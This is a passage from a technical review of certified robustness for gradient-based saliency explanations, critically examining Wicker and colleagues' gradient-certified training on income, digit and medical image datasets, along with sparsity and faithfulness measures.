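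An attack guided by the certificate can therefore settle some of these cases. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues built such an attack against a network's predictions. It found the adversarial example with the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks did, and its median change was more than 10% smaller. They note that such attacks also help measure how tight a certificate is.

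Accuracy has to be reported with both figures because a useless network can have very stable maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues saw this when they replaced the ReLUs of a trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, with a smoother function. Their measure of how far an attack could turn the map fell from 0.61 to 0.00, the best result in their comparison. But accuracy fell from 77% to 10%, no better than chance.

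It also helps to report the share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. If 75% of inputs are correctly classified and 73% are certified, that share could be anywhere from 48% to 73%.

### Income and credit data

The Adult task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the German Credit task is to predict whether someone is a good credit risk. Wicker and colleagues imagined users who slightly change their own details so that the explanation makes the decision look based on protected attributes. The target map has ones for the sensitive features and zeros elsewhere. An attack succeeds if gender ends up among the five features with the largest gradients.

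They plot the results as bars and give no percentages in the text. On Adult, attacks worked against networks with standard training and against networks trained to keep the gradient small at noisy inputs. On German Credit, the networks were generally harder to fool. Gradient-certified training gave the best robustness and the only certificates on both datasets, and Wicker and colleagues found no drop in accuracy. (They also used these datasets to study whether explanations reveal bias, which is a separate question from whether they are stable.)

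The top-five criterion has an advantage over a distance threshold, since multiplying the whole gradient by a constant doesn't change the ranking. But it doesn't quite match the attack, which is designed to bring the map close to the target. To get gender into the top five, an attacker only has to make its gradient larger than the fifth-largest, and it may be easier to do that by lowering another feature's gradient. An attack aimed directly at the ranking might succeed more often, so the attack figures probably overstate the network's robustness. It would also help to know how often gender is in the top five before any attack, because those inputs count as failures even with a budget of zero.

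### Digits and the whole-domain certificate

For MNIST, Wicker and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks with several values of ε_t. They used twenty of the corner masks described earlier, at varying distances from the border, with τ = 0.04. Accuracy reportedly fell by about 2% for each 0.01 increase in ε_t, so raising ε_t from 0.01 to 0.05 would lower accuracy by about eight points.

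Both kinds of network obtained strong certificates against these targets. For the fully connected networks, the certificates held even up to ε = 1.0. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an input interval of that size contains every possible image. Wicker and colleagues conclude that no possible input has its explanation in any corner.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the stated criterion. If h is the mean squared error, a blank map counts as a successful attack, so no box that contains the blank map can be certified. At ε = 1.0 the box very probably contains it, because every pixel's limits include zero whenever a hidden layer has no neuron that is guaranteed to stay on.

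If the explanation is the loss gradient, loose bounds are only part of the problem. The whole domain includes every other image of the same digit, and a reasonably accurate network will classify some of them with high confidence. High confidence makes the loss gradient small, so the explanation maps for these images are nearly blank, and the images count as successful attacks under the literal criterion.

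So the experiment must have measured distance or scaled the gradients in some other way, which Wicker and colleagues don't describe. In their appendix on cosine similarity, they call the main text's measure the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the summed squared differences, so they may have used that. The table compares this reading with three versions of the mean squared error.

| Measure and scaling | Which maps count as a successful attack at τ = 0.04 |
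|---|---|
| Mean squared error, gradients unscaled | Includes a blank map, with an error of 0.032 |
| Mean squared error, brightest pixel scaled to 1 | Includes a map with up to six fully bright pixels outside the block and zeros elsewhere, with an error of at most 31/784, or about 0.0395 |
| Mean squared error, map and target both scaled to length one | Every map, since the error is at most 4/784, or about 0.005 |
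| ℓ₂ norm, gradients unscaled | Only near-exact copies of the mask |

Of these, the ℓ₂ norm fits the whole-domain result best. Under this norm, a blank map is at distance 5 from the mask, 125 times the threshold. An upper limit below 0.96 for any one of the 25 corner pixels is enough for a certificate. This could easily be true, because training on the penalty shrinks weights. It could also stay true for any ε, because the gradient limits stop widening once every neuron is unstable.

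On this reading, the certificate excludes very little. Suppose an attacker produces a map with 0.9 throughout the corner block and zero elsewhere. Its distance from the mask is √(25 × 0.1²) = 0.5, so the attack counts as a failure. Yet if the software rescales the brightness before displaying the map, a user would see exactly the picture the attacker wanted. Visual inspection would also be an odd way to arrive at such a strict threshold, so this reading may be wrong too.

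A more useful certificate would limit the corner's share of the total importance. Let Mᵢ and mᵢ be the largest and smallest possible sizes of the derivative for pixel i within the box. The corner's share can't exceed

Σ_corner Mᵢ / (Σ_corner Mᵢ + Σ_elsewhere mᵢ),

and scaling the whole gradient leaves this ratio unchanged. If the box contains the blank map, every mᵢ is zero and the limit is 100%, so this test would probably certify nothing at ε = 1.0. The whole-domain result is best read as a limit on the size of the corner gradients and not as proof that the explanations are stable.

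Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* about this kind of gap between a formal guarantee and what users take it to mean. They argue that practitioners lack clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes, and that the expectations raised by the word "guaranteed" can create security risks.

### Medical images

The medical tests used three sets of 28 × 28 images: skin lesions (DermaMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST) and blood cells (BloodMNIST). For DermaMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, Wicker and colleagues again used budgets of 0.01 in training and 0.025 in testing for both the image and the weights. The targets were the same twenty corner masks.

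On both datasets, only gradient-certified training produced non-trivial certificates. The standard PneumoniaMNIST network had an average δ above 10, and bounds that wide can prevent certification. If each pixel's interval contains both 0 and 1, the box contains all twenty masks, and the certificate fails for every threshold even if no attack comes close to succeeding.

The next table lists the reported accuracy losses, interpreted as percentage points, alongside the size of each test set. The last column gives the accuracy that *MedMNIST v2* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2021) reports for a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on the same images.

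| Dataset | Test images | Reported loss | Equivalent in images | ResNet-18 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST | 2,005 | 5% | about 100 | 73.5% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 624 | 3% | about 19 | 85.4% |
| BloodMNIST | 3,421 | 20% | about 684 | 95.8% |

The 3% loss of accuracy on PneumoniaMNIST amounts to only nineteen X-rays. For two networks with accuracies near 85%, tested on separate samples the size of this test set, the standard error of the difference is about two points. Testing both on the same images usually reduces the standard error, but the true loss could still be close to zero or noticeably larger than 3%.

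The loss of accuracy on BloodMNIST is far too large to be due to chance. If the small convolutional network started out about as accurate as the ResNet-18, its error rate would have risen from roughly 4% to 24%. Auto-sklearn, a tool that automates conventional machine learning, reached 87.8% accuracy in Yang and colleagues' benchmark.

The best-known result is a rise in certified robustness against input changes from 0% to 73%, but it isn't entirely clear which dataset this belongs to. The caption that reports it mentions DermaMNIST but gives an accuracy loss of 20%. The main text puts the DermaMNIST loss at 5%, while the appendix gives 20% for BloodMNIST. The 20% and the 73% appear in the same sentence and presumably describe the same network, so the 73% probably belongs to BloodMNIST, which had the largest accuracy loss of the six datasets.

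Wicker and colleagues also misdescribe two of the datasets. DermaMNIST has seven classes, not the eleven they report. BloodMNIST contains eight groups of normal cells from people without blood disease, not eight blood disorders, as they state. A saliency map for BloodMNIST can therefore show what distinguishes one kind of healthy cell from another, but not what marks a disease. Yang and colleagues state that none of their datasets is intended for clinical use, because shrinking the images so much may remove signs of disease.

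### Comparison with other training losses

An appendix compares gradient-certified training with the heuristic losses described earlier. The test budget was ε = 0.0125 on MNIST. On PneumoniaMNIST it was ε = 0.02, with no change to the weights. Wicker and colleagues chose these smaller budgets so that the other methods would achieve measurable results.

All the methods resisted attacks to some degree on MNIST. Gradient-certified training had the highest certified robustness on both datasets, well ahead of the second-best method, which penalises the gradient's size at noisy inputs. The paper also shows these results in bar charts, without giving percentages in the text.

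The certification results depend heavily on the budget. With standard training, Wicker and colleagues could certify nothing useful on PneumoniaMNIST at 0.025, whereas at 0.02 a simple penalty on the gradient's size produced some certificates. They claim in their abstract that only their method yields certificates on all six datasets, which is compatible with another method yielding some on two of them. Plotting certified robustness against a range of budgets would show how far apart the methods are, which a single budget can't.

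The comparison also favours gradient-certified training because every network's certificate comes from interval bound propagation, and only gradient-certified training is designed to narrow those bounds. A network trained with another loss might have equally stable explanations but much looser bounds. The penalty on gradient size may come second partly because it shrinks weights, which also tightens the bounds. Attack robustness doesn't have this bias, but it depends on how strong the attack is. Running an exact solver on a few small networks would help to distinguish fragile explanations from loose bounds.

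This comparison omits prediction-certified training, the most obvious alternative given how far it had already lowered δ on PneumoniaMNIST. Without its certified robustness at the same budget and a similar accuracy, readers can't tell how much the gradient penalty adds to an existing method.

### Stronger attacks, repeated runs and larger networks

Both test attacks are versions of methods from 2019: the input attack of Dombrowski and colleagues and a locally bounded form of the weight attack of Heo and colleagues. Neither was designed for gradient-certified training. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, exposed inflated claims across the literature on prediction robustness.

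One common cause is gradient masking, where an attack fails because the derivative it uses is wrong or uninformative. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for voting data that were so confident that their derivatives rounded to exactly zero. A modified loss made the attacks work again. The same could happen with explanations, because a very confident network's loss gradient is near zero and changes very little from one input to the next.

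Mehrpanah and colleagues explain the log-probability, whose second derivatives aren't zero, so they don't have to replace the ReLUs during an attack. But within one linear piece of a ReLU network, those derivatives reflect only changes in the probabilities and don't show whether a neuron is about to switch. An attack could therefore miss changes that a certificate has to allow for. A careful test would try several starting points, attack a softplus copy as well as the original, and target the unstable neurons directly.

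The attack used for testing should also differ from any used in training. Ghitu and colleagues, who later applied gradient bounds to shortcut features, note that large models tend to learn the patterns of the attacks they train on. A network trained on the gradient-difference loss could therefore look robust against a similar attack but fail against a different one.

Wicker and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. They define certified robustness separately for changes to the input and changes to the weights. Neither certificate covers an attacker who changes both at once, although the method can compute bounds for the combination.

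Their networks were small, and larger ones may lose a different amount of accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 224 × 224 photographs and measured the greatest distance an attack could put between two maps scaled to length one, with a penalty for changing the output. Raising the learning rate cut this distance from 0.61 ± 0.5 to 0.10 ± 0.2, while accuracy rose from 77 ± 3% to 83 ± 2%. These results come from attacks alone, so they can't replace a certificate. But they suggest that explanations can be made steadier without losing accuracy, and that some of the loss in the 2022 experiments may come from training against loose bounds.

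## Whether the explanations become linear and sparse

Wicker and colleagues also claim that their training makes a network behave linearly around each input and makes its saliency maps sparse, with a few pixels carrying most of the importance. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a network can have one property without the other. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ is linear, but its map gives all four features equal weight. With the same four inputs, the score x₁² has a map with at most one non-zero entry, but it isn't linear because its gradient changes with x₁.

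### From a constant gradient to a linear function

The change in a score between two points x and x + d of the input interval is, as before, the slope added up along the line between them. If the gradient is the same vector v throughout the interval, this gives

f(x + d) = f(x) + v · d.

This is an affine function, a linear function plus a constant. If the gradient varies and v is its value at x, the score differs from this formula by at most ε Σᵢ δᵢ, the same limit as for the loss. For the earlier network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (0.6, 0.2) with ε = 0.1, the widths δ₁ and δ₂ are both 2, so the difference is at most 0.4. The largest actual difference is 0.2, at (0.5, 0.3), where the formula predicts 0.6 and the score is 0.8.

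On PneumoniaMNIST, the reported comparison of training methods implies an average width of roughly 0.0003. With 784 pixels and a budget of 0.01, that would keep the loss within about 0.002 of a linear function. A loss with a very small gradient would also be this close to linear.

The weight budget γ_t leaves the input fixed, but changing the weights can have the same effect as changing the input. If every first-layer weight attached to feature i is multiplied by 1 + sᵢ, where |sᵢ| ≤ γ_t, the altered network gives x the score that the original network gives to an input with features xᵢ(1 + sᵢ). Its derivative for feature i is the original network's derivative at that other input, multiplied by 1 + sᵢ. Keeping the gradient steady under all permitted weights therefore also limits how much it varies between nearby inputs. At (0.6, 0.2) with γ_t = 0.1, these inputs have x₁ between 0.54 and 0.66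 and x₂ between 0.18 and 0.22. A feature whose value is zero stays at zero under this scaling, so the weight budget doesn't cover changes to it.

### The half-moons experiments

The points in the half-moons dataset form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class, so a good classifier needs a curved boundary. Wicker and colleagues trained one series of networks with increasing ε_t and another with increasing γ_t. In both series, the boundary became straighter, and at the most extreme setting it was a single straight line. They add that nobody would train this way in practice, because a linear model performs considerably worse.

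A straight boundary is weaker evidence of linearity than a constant gradient. For example, the score (w · x)³ has a straight boundary, but its gradient grows with the square of the distance from that boundary. The plots support the claim that the penalty removes bends from the boundary, but D has to provide the limit on departures from linearity. Wicker and colleagues report neither accuracies nor a numerical measure of linearity for these networks.

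They also compared their penalty with two heuristic ones, and all three smoothed the boundary. Hessian regularisation left it curved. The method labelled "L2", a name used elsewhere in the paper for the penalty on the gradient's size at noisy inputs, straightened it almost as much as gradient-certified training did. Gradient-certified training produced a slightly more linear boundary at extreme settings.

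The formulas suggest a reason for the curved boundaries, although Wicker and colleagues don't test it. In a simple example, data are spread evenly along a line of length 1, and the slope of the score has to rise by 1 in total. If the slope jumps at one point, only data within ε of the jump have a non-zero width. These are a fraction 2ε of the data and each has width 1, so the average width is 2ε. If the slope rises steadily along the whole line, every width is 2ε and the average is the same, apart from small effects at the ends. Making the slope change more gradually therefore doesn't reduce the average width, which falls only if the slope changes less overall or changes where there are no data.

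The Hessian penalty squares the second derivative. For the same total bend, the average square is 1 if the bend covers the whole line and 10 if it covers a tenth of it, so training can lower the penalty by spreading the bend out. The activation function may be another, simpler reason. Wicker and colleagues used softplus for Hessian regularisation in their other experiments, and if they used it here, the network was already built from curved functions.

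Work on adversarial training may explain the effect of the penalty on gradient size. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) relate a penalty on the average size of the gradient to the length of the decision boundary. Bends make a boundary longer, so this penalty favours straighter boundaries, though it doesn't require a constant gradient.

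Prediction-certified training did not straighten the boundary, even with a heavy weight on its certified loss. This is consistent with the earlier counterexamples. Wicker and colleagues mark one area of the plot where they think the input gradient may mislead a user about what separates the classes.

### What the medical maps show

The 2022 paper's evidence for sparsity is visual. For DermaMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST, Wicker and colleagues show explanations of the first test image to avoid cherry-picking. For several explanation methods, they describe the maps from gradient-certified networks as sparser and more closely tied to intuitively important parts of the image. They also report a significant improvement in sparsity for BloodMNIST.

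Another set of PneumoniaMNIST maps compares three training methods. The map from prediction-certified training looks sparser than the one from standard training, and the map from gradient-certified training looks sparser still. Using the first image guards against picking a flattering example, but it doesn't show how much maps vary across the test set. Wicker and colleagues report no numerical measure of sparsity for any of these networks.

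One such index is the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, applied it to saliency maps. To compute it for a map with d features, take the absolute values, sort them from smallest to largest as a₁, …, a_d, and let S be their sum. Then

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (aₖ/S) · (d − k + ½)/d.

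For the map (0, 0, 1, 3), S is 4. The third feature contributes (1/4) × (1.5/4) = 0.09375 to the sum and the fourth contributes (3/4) × (0.5/4), which is also 0.09375. So G = 1 − 2 × 0.1875 = 0.625. Other maps with four features give these values:

| Map | Gini index |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 1, 3) | 0.57 |
| (0, 0, 1, 3) | 0.625 |
| (0, 0, 10, 30) | 0.625 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.75 |

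The index doesn't require exact zeros, and it stays the same when the whole map is multiplied by a constant. Its maximum is 1 − 1/d, as *Low Rank Optimization for Efficient Deep Learning* (2023) notes, so it can come very close to 1 for an image with hundreds of pixels.

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested common indices against six properties one might expect of a sparsity measure. Only the Gini index had all six. The Hoyer index, which is based on the ratio of a vector's ℓ₂ norm to its ℓ₁ norm, lacked one because its value changes if every entry is duplicated. This matters only when comparing maps with different numbers of pixels.

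### Possible causes of the sparser maps

If the weights are fixed, the penalty D doesn't directly reward zeros in the map. For example, the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ has the least sparse map possible, but its true widths are all zero and D = 0. Any sparsity must therefore arise indirectly. Wicker and colleagues don't investigate how, so the causes below are hypotheses.

The penalty shrinks the weights around unstable neurons, possibly unevenly. With one hidden layer, the derivative of the summed widths with respect to an unstable neuron's incoming weight has the same magnitude as the neuron's output weight, whatever the size of the incoming weight. All of that neuron's incoming weights therefore shrink by the same amount, so the smallest reach zero first. Suppose an unstable neuron has output weight 1 and incoming weights 1 and 0.1. If a step subtracts 0.1 times the derivative and the output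 weight stays fixed, the incoming weights become 0.9 and 0. The Gini index of the neuron's contribution to the map rises from 0.41 to 0.50, the maximum for two features.

This explanation requires the penalty to be a sum, not the ℓ₂ norm given in the appendix. For a single unstable neuron, the ℓ₂ version shrinks all the incoming weights in proportion to their size, which leaves the Gini index unchanged. We would need to know which version produced the published maps to tell whether the explanation could apply to them.

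Experiments by Chalasani and colleagues also give some reason for doubt. In logistic regression, an ℓ₁ penalty on the weights made explanations almost as sparse as adversarial training did, but in convolutional networks with similar accuracy it helped much less. Sparse weights are therefore not enough to explain sparse maps in deeper networks, at least under adversarial training. The result doesn't rule out weight shrinkage here, because the gradient penalty acts on particular paths and not on all weights equally.

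The weight budget offers a more direct route. Scaling all of the last layer's weights by 1 + γ_t or 1 − γ_t scales a class score's gradient by the same factor without switching any neuron on or off. Every width is then at least 2γ_t|vᵢ|, so that

D ≥ 2γ_t Σᵢ |vᵢ|.

(The same limit applies to the computed widths for the loss gradient, because interval arithmetic treats the predicted probabilities and the last layer's weights as independent.) The sum of absolute values is the ℓ₁ norm of the map, and penalising it is a standard way to encourage zeros. Wicker and colleagues trained the medical networks with γ_t = 0.01 and α = 0.5, so the penalty αD was at least 0.01 times the ℓ₁ norm of the map. This bound also assumes that D is a sum. With the ℓ₂ version, the lower limit involves the ℓ₂ norm of the map, and penalising that norm doesn't favour zeros.

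The weight budget could also explain the order of the three PneumoniaMNIST maps. For a linear score w · x, input changes within the budget ε can lower the margin by up to ε Σ|wᵢ|, so prediction-certified training penalises the ℓ₁ norm of the weights. Gradient-certified training with fixed weights adds no penalty here, so one would expect prediction-certified training to give the sparser map, but in the published pictures the gradient-certified map is sparser.

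Unused pixels may matter on other datasets. The corners of most MNIST digits are black, with a value of zero. In a fully connected network, the derivative of the classification loss with respect to a first-layer weight includes the pixel's value as a factor, so weights attached to pixels that are always zero never move from their random starting values. These weights show up as noise in the saliency map. The gradient penalty's derivative doesn't have this factor, so the penalty can shrink them. This explanation is less convincing for the medical maps, because a convolutional network reuses the same first-layer weights across the whole image.

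The display can also make a map look sparser than it is. If a viewer can't distinguish values below 0.2 from zero, the map (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 4) appears to have four important pixels. A map with a tenth of those values appears to have only one, although both have the same Gini index. Wicker and colleagues don't say whether the maps in each comparison share a brightness scale. A shared scale would make the maps of networks with small gradients look sparser. Computing the Gini index of the raw gradients would show whether the maps are in fact sparser. Comparing networks of similar accuracy trained with and without a weight budget would test the ℓ₁ explanation.

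### Measured sparsity under adversarial training

Adversarial training has been linked to sparser maps for much longer. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) reported from pictures that these networks' maps were sparser and followed the outlines of objects. The usual explanation is that adversarial training acts approximately like adding an ℓ₁ penalty on the map. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the best first-order attack moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a gradient of (3, −1), that attack is (ε, −ε), and it raises the loss by about 4ε, which is ε times the ℓ₁ norm of the gradient.

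Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, used this argument to design attacks that correspond to other penalties as well. They trained EfficientNet classifiers on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes. The results for the ℓ₁ version were:

| Training | Gini index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.5% | 89.0% |
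| ε = 0.01 | 56.7% | 90.5% |
| ε = 0.05 | 62.0% | 84.1% |
| ε = 0.10 | 65.5% | 78.9% |

Accuracy did not fall over the first ten points of added sparsity, but it fell by more than eleven points over the next nine. Setting ε = 0.01 corresponds to the coefficient of 0.01 calculated above for the medical networks. This makes the ℓ₁ explanation plausible, although the datasets and architectures differ.

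Gong and colleagues also tried adding a gradient penalty directly to the loss, without attacks. They judged from example maps that this failed to produce structured explanations, and they blamed the difficulty of optimising such a loss. Gradient-certified training also adds a gradient-based penalty to the loss, so training may not achieve what the penalty favours at its minimum, even if the argument about that minimum is correct.

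Lunk and colleagues replace the first-order argument with a theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their objective closely resembles adversarial training with weight decay. As the data and the number of neurons grow and the attack budget shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible classification loss. Among classifiers with this loss, it has the smallest combination of average gradient norm and complexity. When the attack's change to each pixel is limited separately, the gradient norm is the ℓ₁ norm, which favours zeros. Limiting the attack's Euclidean length instead gives the Euclidean norm, which does not. The theorem concerns an idealised limit, but they also measured sparser maps in trained networks, using the Hoyer index and a count based on a threshold.

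More recent measurements suggest that sparser explanations can be less stable. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. For each dataset, they evaluated 1,000 test images that all three networks classified correctly. "Output instability" in the table is one of the three measures by Agarwal and colleagues. It is the relative change in the map divided by the change in the class scores, taking the largest ratio found among nearby inputs with the same prediction. Lower is better.

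| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Gini index | Output instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Standard | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette | Standard | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 |
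| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 |
| | Adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 |

Adversarial training raised both sparsity and output instability on every dataset. Smoothing kept the sparsity and lowered the instability, but only slightly on CIFAR-10 and never to the level of standard training. When Bhusal and colleagues instead added random noise to the images, adversarial training made the maps more stable and smoothing helped further. The trade-off therefore applies only to stability relative to changes in the output.

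Some of the measured instability may come from how the score is calculated. It divides each feature's change by that feature's original importance, which gives great weight to features that had almost none, and a sparse map has many of these. A derivative that moves from 0.1 to 0.15 has a relative change of 0.5, while one that moves from 0.001 to 0.011 has a relative change of 10. Adversarial training also makes the class scores less sensitive to the input, which reduces a number that the instability score divides by. Both effects can raise the instability score even when the map changes no more than before. A certificate on absolute widths wouldn't reflect either effect.

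The gain in sparsity also depends heavily on the set-up. On ImageNette, Bhusal and colleagues raised the Gini index by only 0.02 and lost more than 25 points of accuracy, while Gong and colleagues raised it by 0.10 with no loss of accuracy. The two groups used different architectures, and Bhusal and colleagues trained against attacks with twenty steps while Gong and colleagues used one. Gong and colleagues also found that attacks with several steps gave less sparse maps in the ℓ₁ version. A sparsity figure from one training method is therefore weak evidence of what gradient-certified training would achieve on the same images.

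Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate, from 1 to 5, whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision. The average rating was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 for adversarial training with smoothing. In a side-by-side comparison, 58% found the smoothed version easiest to understand, 27% chose plain adversarial training and 15% chose standard training. Participants often described the plain adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete", and some said these maps missed structure around the object.

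## Whether a stable explanation is a truthful one

The students' ratings measure how informative the maps looked to them, but not whether the maps describe the network correctly, a property called faithfulness or fidelity. A map that never changes could still be wrong every time. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. One can make this argument precise for the input gradient.

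### How well the map predicts nearby scores

At the input x itself, the gradient v is always correct, because it is simply the derivative. At a nearby input x′, someone reading the map would expect the score to have changed by v · (x′ − x). The error in that prediction adds up the differences between the gradient and v along the line from x to x′. No derivative there differs from vᵢ by more than δᵢ, and no feature moves by more than ε, which gives the limit from the previous section:

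|f(x′) − [f(x) + v · (x′ − x)]| ≤ ε Σᵢ δᵢ.

For the network 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.3) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) at (0.6, 0.2), the map (3, −1) is exact when ε = 0.04. When ε = 0.1, the error bound is twice the largest actual error. The bound is calculated as if the gradient had changed along the whole line from (0.6, 0.2) to the worst point, (0.5, 0.3), but the first neuron doesn't switch off until halfway along it.

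The same bound limits infidelity, a common measure of faithfulness. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the average squared difference between the change in score that an explanation predicts and the actual change. If all the changes to the input stay within the interval, the gradient's infidelity is at most (ε Σᵢ δᵢ)². In the example with ε = 0.1, the infidelity for uniformly random changes is about 0.0008, or a typical error of 0.03.

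For a fixed network, stability and faithfulness can conflict, since an explanation that stays the same while the gradient changes must be wrong somewhere. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, note that faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity can't all be at their best unless the function has constant gradients. But constant gradients only resolve the conflict between faithfulness and robustness. For example, the faithful map for a linear score may be (3, −1), which is neither smooth nor as simple as a blank map. Gradient-certified training changes the network instead of the explanation, and moves it towards constant gradients, where the same explanation can be both stable and faithful. This is the best reason to think that its stable maps are also truthful.

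Truthfulness here means predicting the effect of small changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares infidelity with measures based on removing or keeping the important features, and shows that different criteria can rank the same two explanations differently. The example network shows why removal is a separate test. With ε = 0.04 its map is exact, and extrapolating from it predicts that setting the first feature to zero lowers the score by 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The score falls by only 0.8, because the first neuron switches off early in that change.

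### The bias-detection study

Wicker and colleagues also tested whether stable explanations help reveal bias. In the Adult and German Credit data, they assigned a positive label to a random proportion p of the majority group and a negative label to the same proportion of the minority group. They trained networks with several methods and measured the sensitive feature's share of the gradient, |vⱼ| / Σᵢ|vᵢ|. In a truthful explanation, this share should grow as the network relies more on the feature.

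They report that gradient-certified networks revealed the bias much more readily than the others, and suggest that local linearity makes the explanations better calibrated. The results appear only as plots. They also checked that the poisoned labels had made the networks less fair. The predicted probabilities for people who differed only in sensitive features moved further apart as p rose. A measure of group fairness also worsened on Adult, but the trend on German Credit was less clear.

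However, a larger share doesn't necessarily mean a more truthful map. Gradient-certified training shrinks weights, and the resulting simpler network might rely more on the one feature that predicts the poisoned labels. In that case the training would have made the network more biased, and the maps from the other methods could be just as accurate. Plotting the share against each network's measured unfairness, instead of against p, would help distinguish a more truthful map from a more biased network.

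A sensitive feature with only two values poses a further problem. Suppose the score is x₁ + 2·ReLU(g − 0.5), where g is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. With ε = 0.1, δ is zero for everyone, so the map is perfectly certified. It gives g two-thirds of the total importance for people with g = 1 and none for people with g = 0. Yet switching g from 0 to 1 always adds 1 to the score, so the map fails to show the bias for people with g = 0.

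Wicker and colleagues say the method may supplement a fairness analysis, but they warn that it should not replace rigorous evaluation during training and continuous audits afterwards.

### An explanation of a different network

Gradient-certified training produces a new network, usually a simpler one, and the certificate applies only to that network. If a bank used the old network to refuse a loan last year, the new network's map can't explain the refusal. This matters less for future decisions, because the new network will make them.

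Retraining can also improve both properties. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. The gradient's sensitivity, the largest change they found in the map for a small change to the input, fell from 2.32 to 0.21, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. But infidelity scales with the square of the network's scores, so dividing the scores by 2.6 would produce the same fall in infidelity without making the network any closer to linear.

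However, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) found that when training used explanations to steer a model away from shortcuts, better model behaviour did not imply more faithful explanations. *φ-Table* (2025) likewise notes that robust training can reduce sensitivity without necessarily preserving faithfulness. The 20% loss of accuracy on the blood-cell images also means that even a perfectly truthful map would describe a much worse classifier.

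### Stable because it is blank

The easiest way to make an explanation stable is to give every input the same map. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a map has the lowest possible sensitivity but may be nonsense, and *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes the same extreme case. Measuring infidelity can reveal the problem. In the example network with ε = 0.1, a blank map has an infidelity of about 0.029, 35 times that of the gradient.

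Gradient-certified training can't attach an arbitrary blank map to a network, because the map has to be the network's own derivative. If the gradient of a score is zero throughout the interval, the score is constant there, so the blank map is true but contains very little information. A blank loss gradient is more misleading, because it may reflect only the network's high confidence.

A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues suggests that a steadier map isn't necessarily more informative. They trained classifiers on pictures with a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other, so that one network relied only on the image and another only on the caption. Sixteen people then used explanations to work out which half a network relied on, giving 32 answers for each explanation method. They were right 47% of the time with the plain gradient and 50% with SmoothGrad, one answer apart and neither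 better than guessing. In other tests, SmoothGrad made the gradient's maps much steadier on MNIST and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. With an explanation designed to minimise infidelity, people were right 88% of the time, although this method had the advantage of using the picture's division into two halves.

### Similar inputs or similar outputs

A certificate requires similar maps for all inputs in the interval, even if the network gives them different scores. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that this confuses a weakness of the network with a weakness of the explanation method. They count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close together and their scores for the predicted class differ by no more than a set limit. Their measure is the average Euclidean distance between the original input's map and the maps of inputs similar to it.

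In the example network, the score at (0.6, 0.2) is 1.0. With ε = 0.1, the first neuron can switch off only where the score is 0.9 or less. If the limit on the score difference is 0.05, every similar input in the interval has the gradient (3, −1), so the explanation is perfectly robust by this measure, although δ is (2, 2).

Kiourti and colleagues found similar inputs by training a separate generative adversarial network for each image, using about 1,500 copies of that image. Such a network learns to produce images like its training images. As printed, their training loss encourages the score to fall by at least the limit, whereas their definition requires a difference of at most the limit. They tested accurate and deliberately undertrained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and chest X-rays. According to their plots, the new measure ranked the explanation methods in the same order for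 both kinds of network, while an older measure based on nearby inputs did not.

Equal scores can still have different causes. The first two-feature network, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂), had the same score at two nearby inputs, but its map highlighted a different feature at each. Both maps are truthful, yet the new measure would count the change as a lack of robustness. An average over generated images can also miss a rare but successful attack. A certificate covers every input in the interval, including those with similar scores, and guarantees that no map there is further than √(Σᵢ δᵢ²) from the original.

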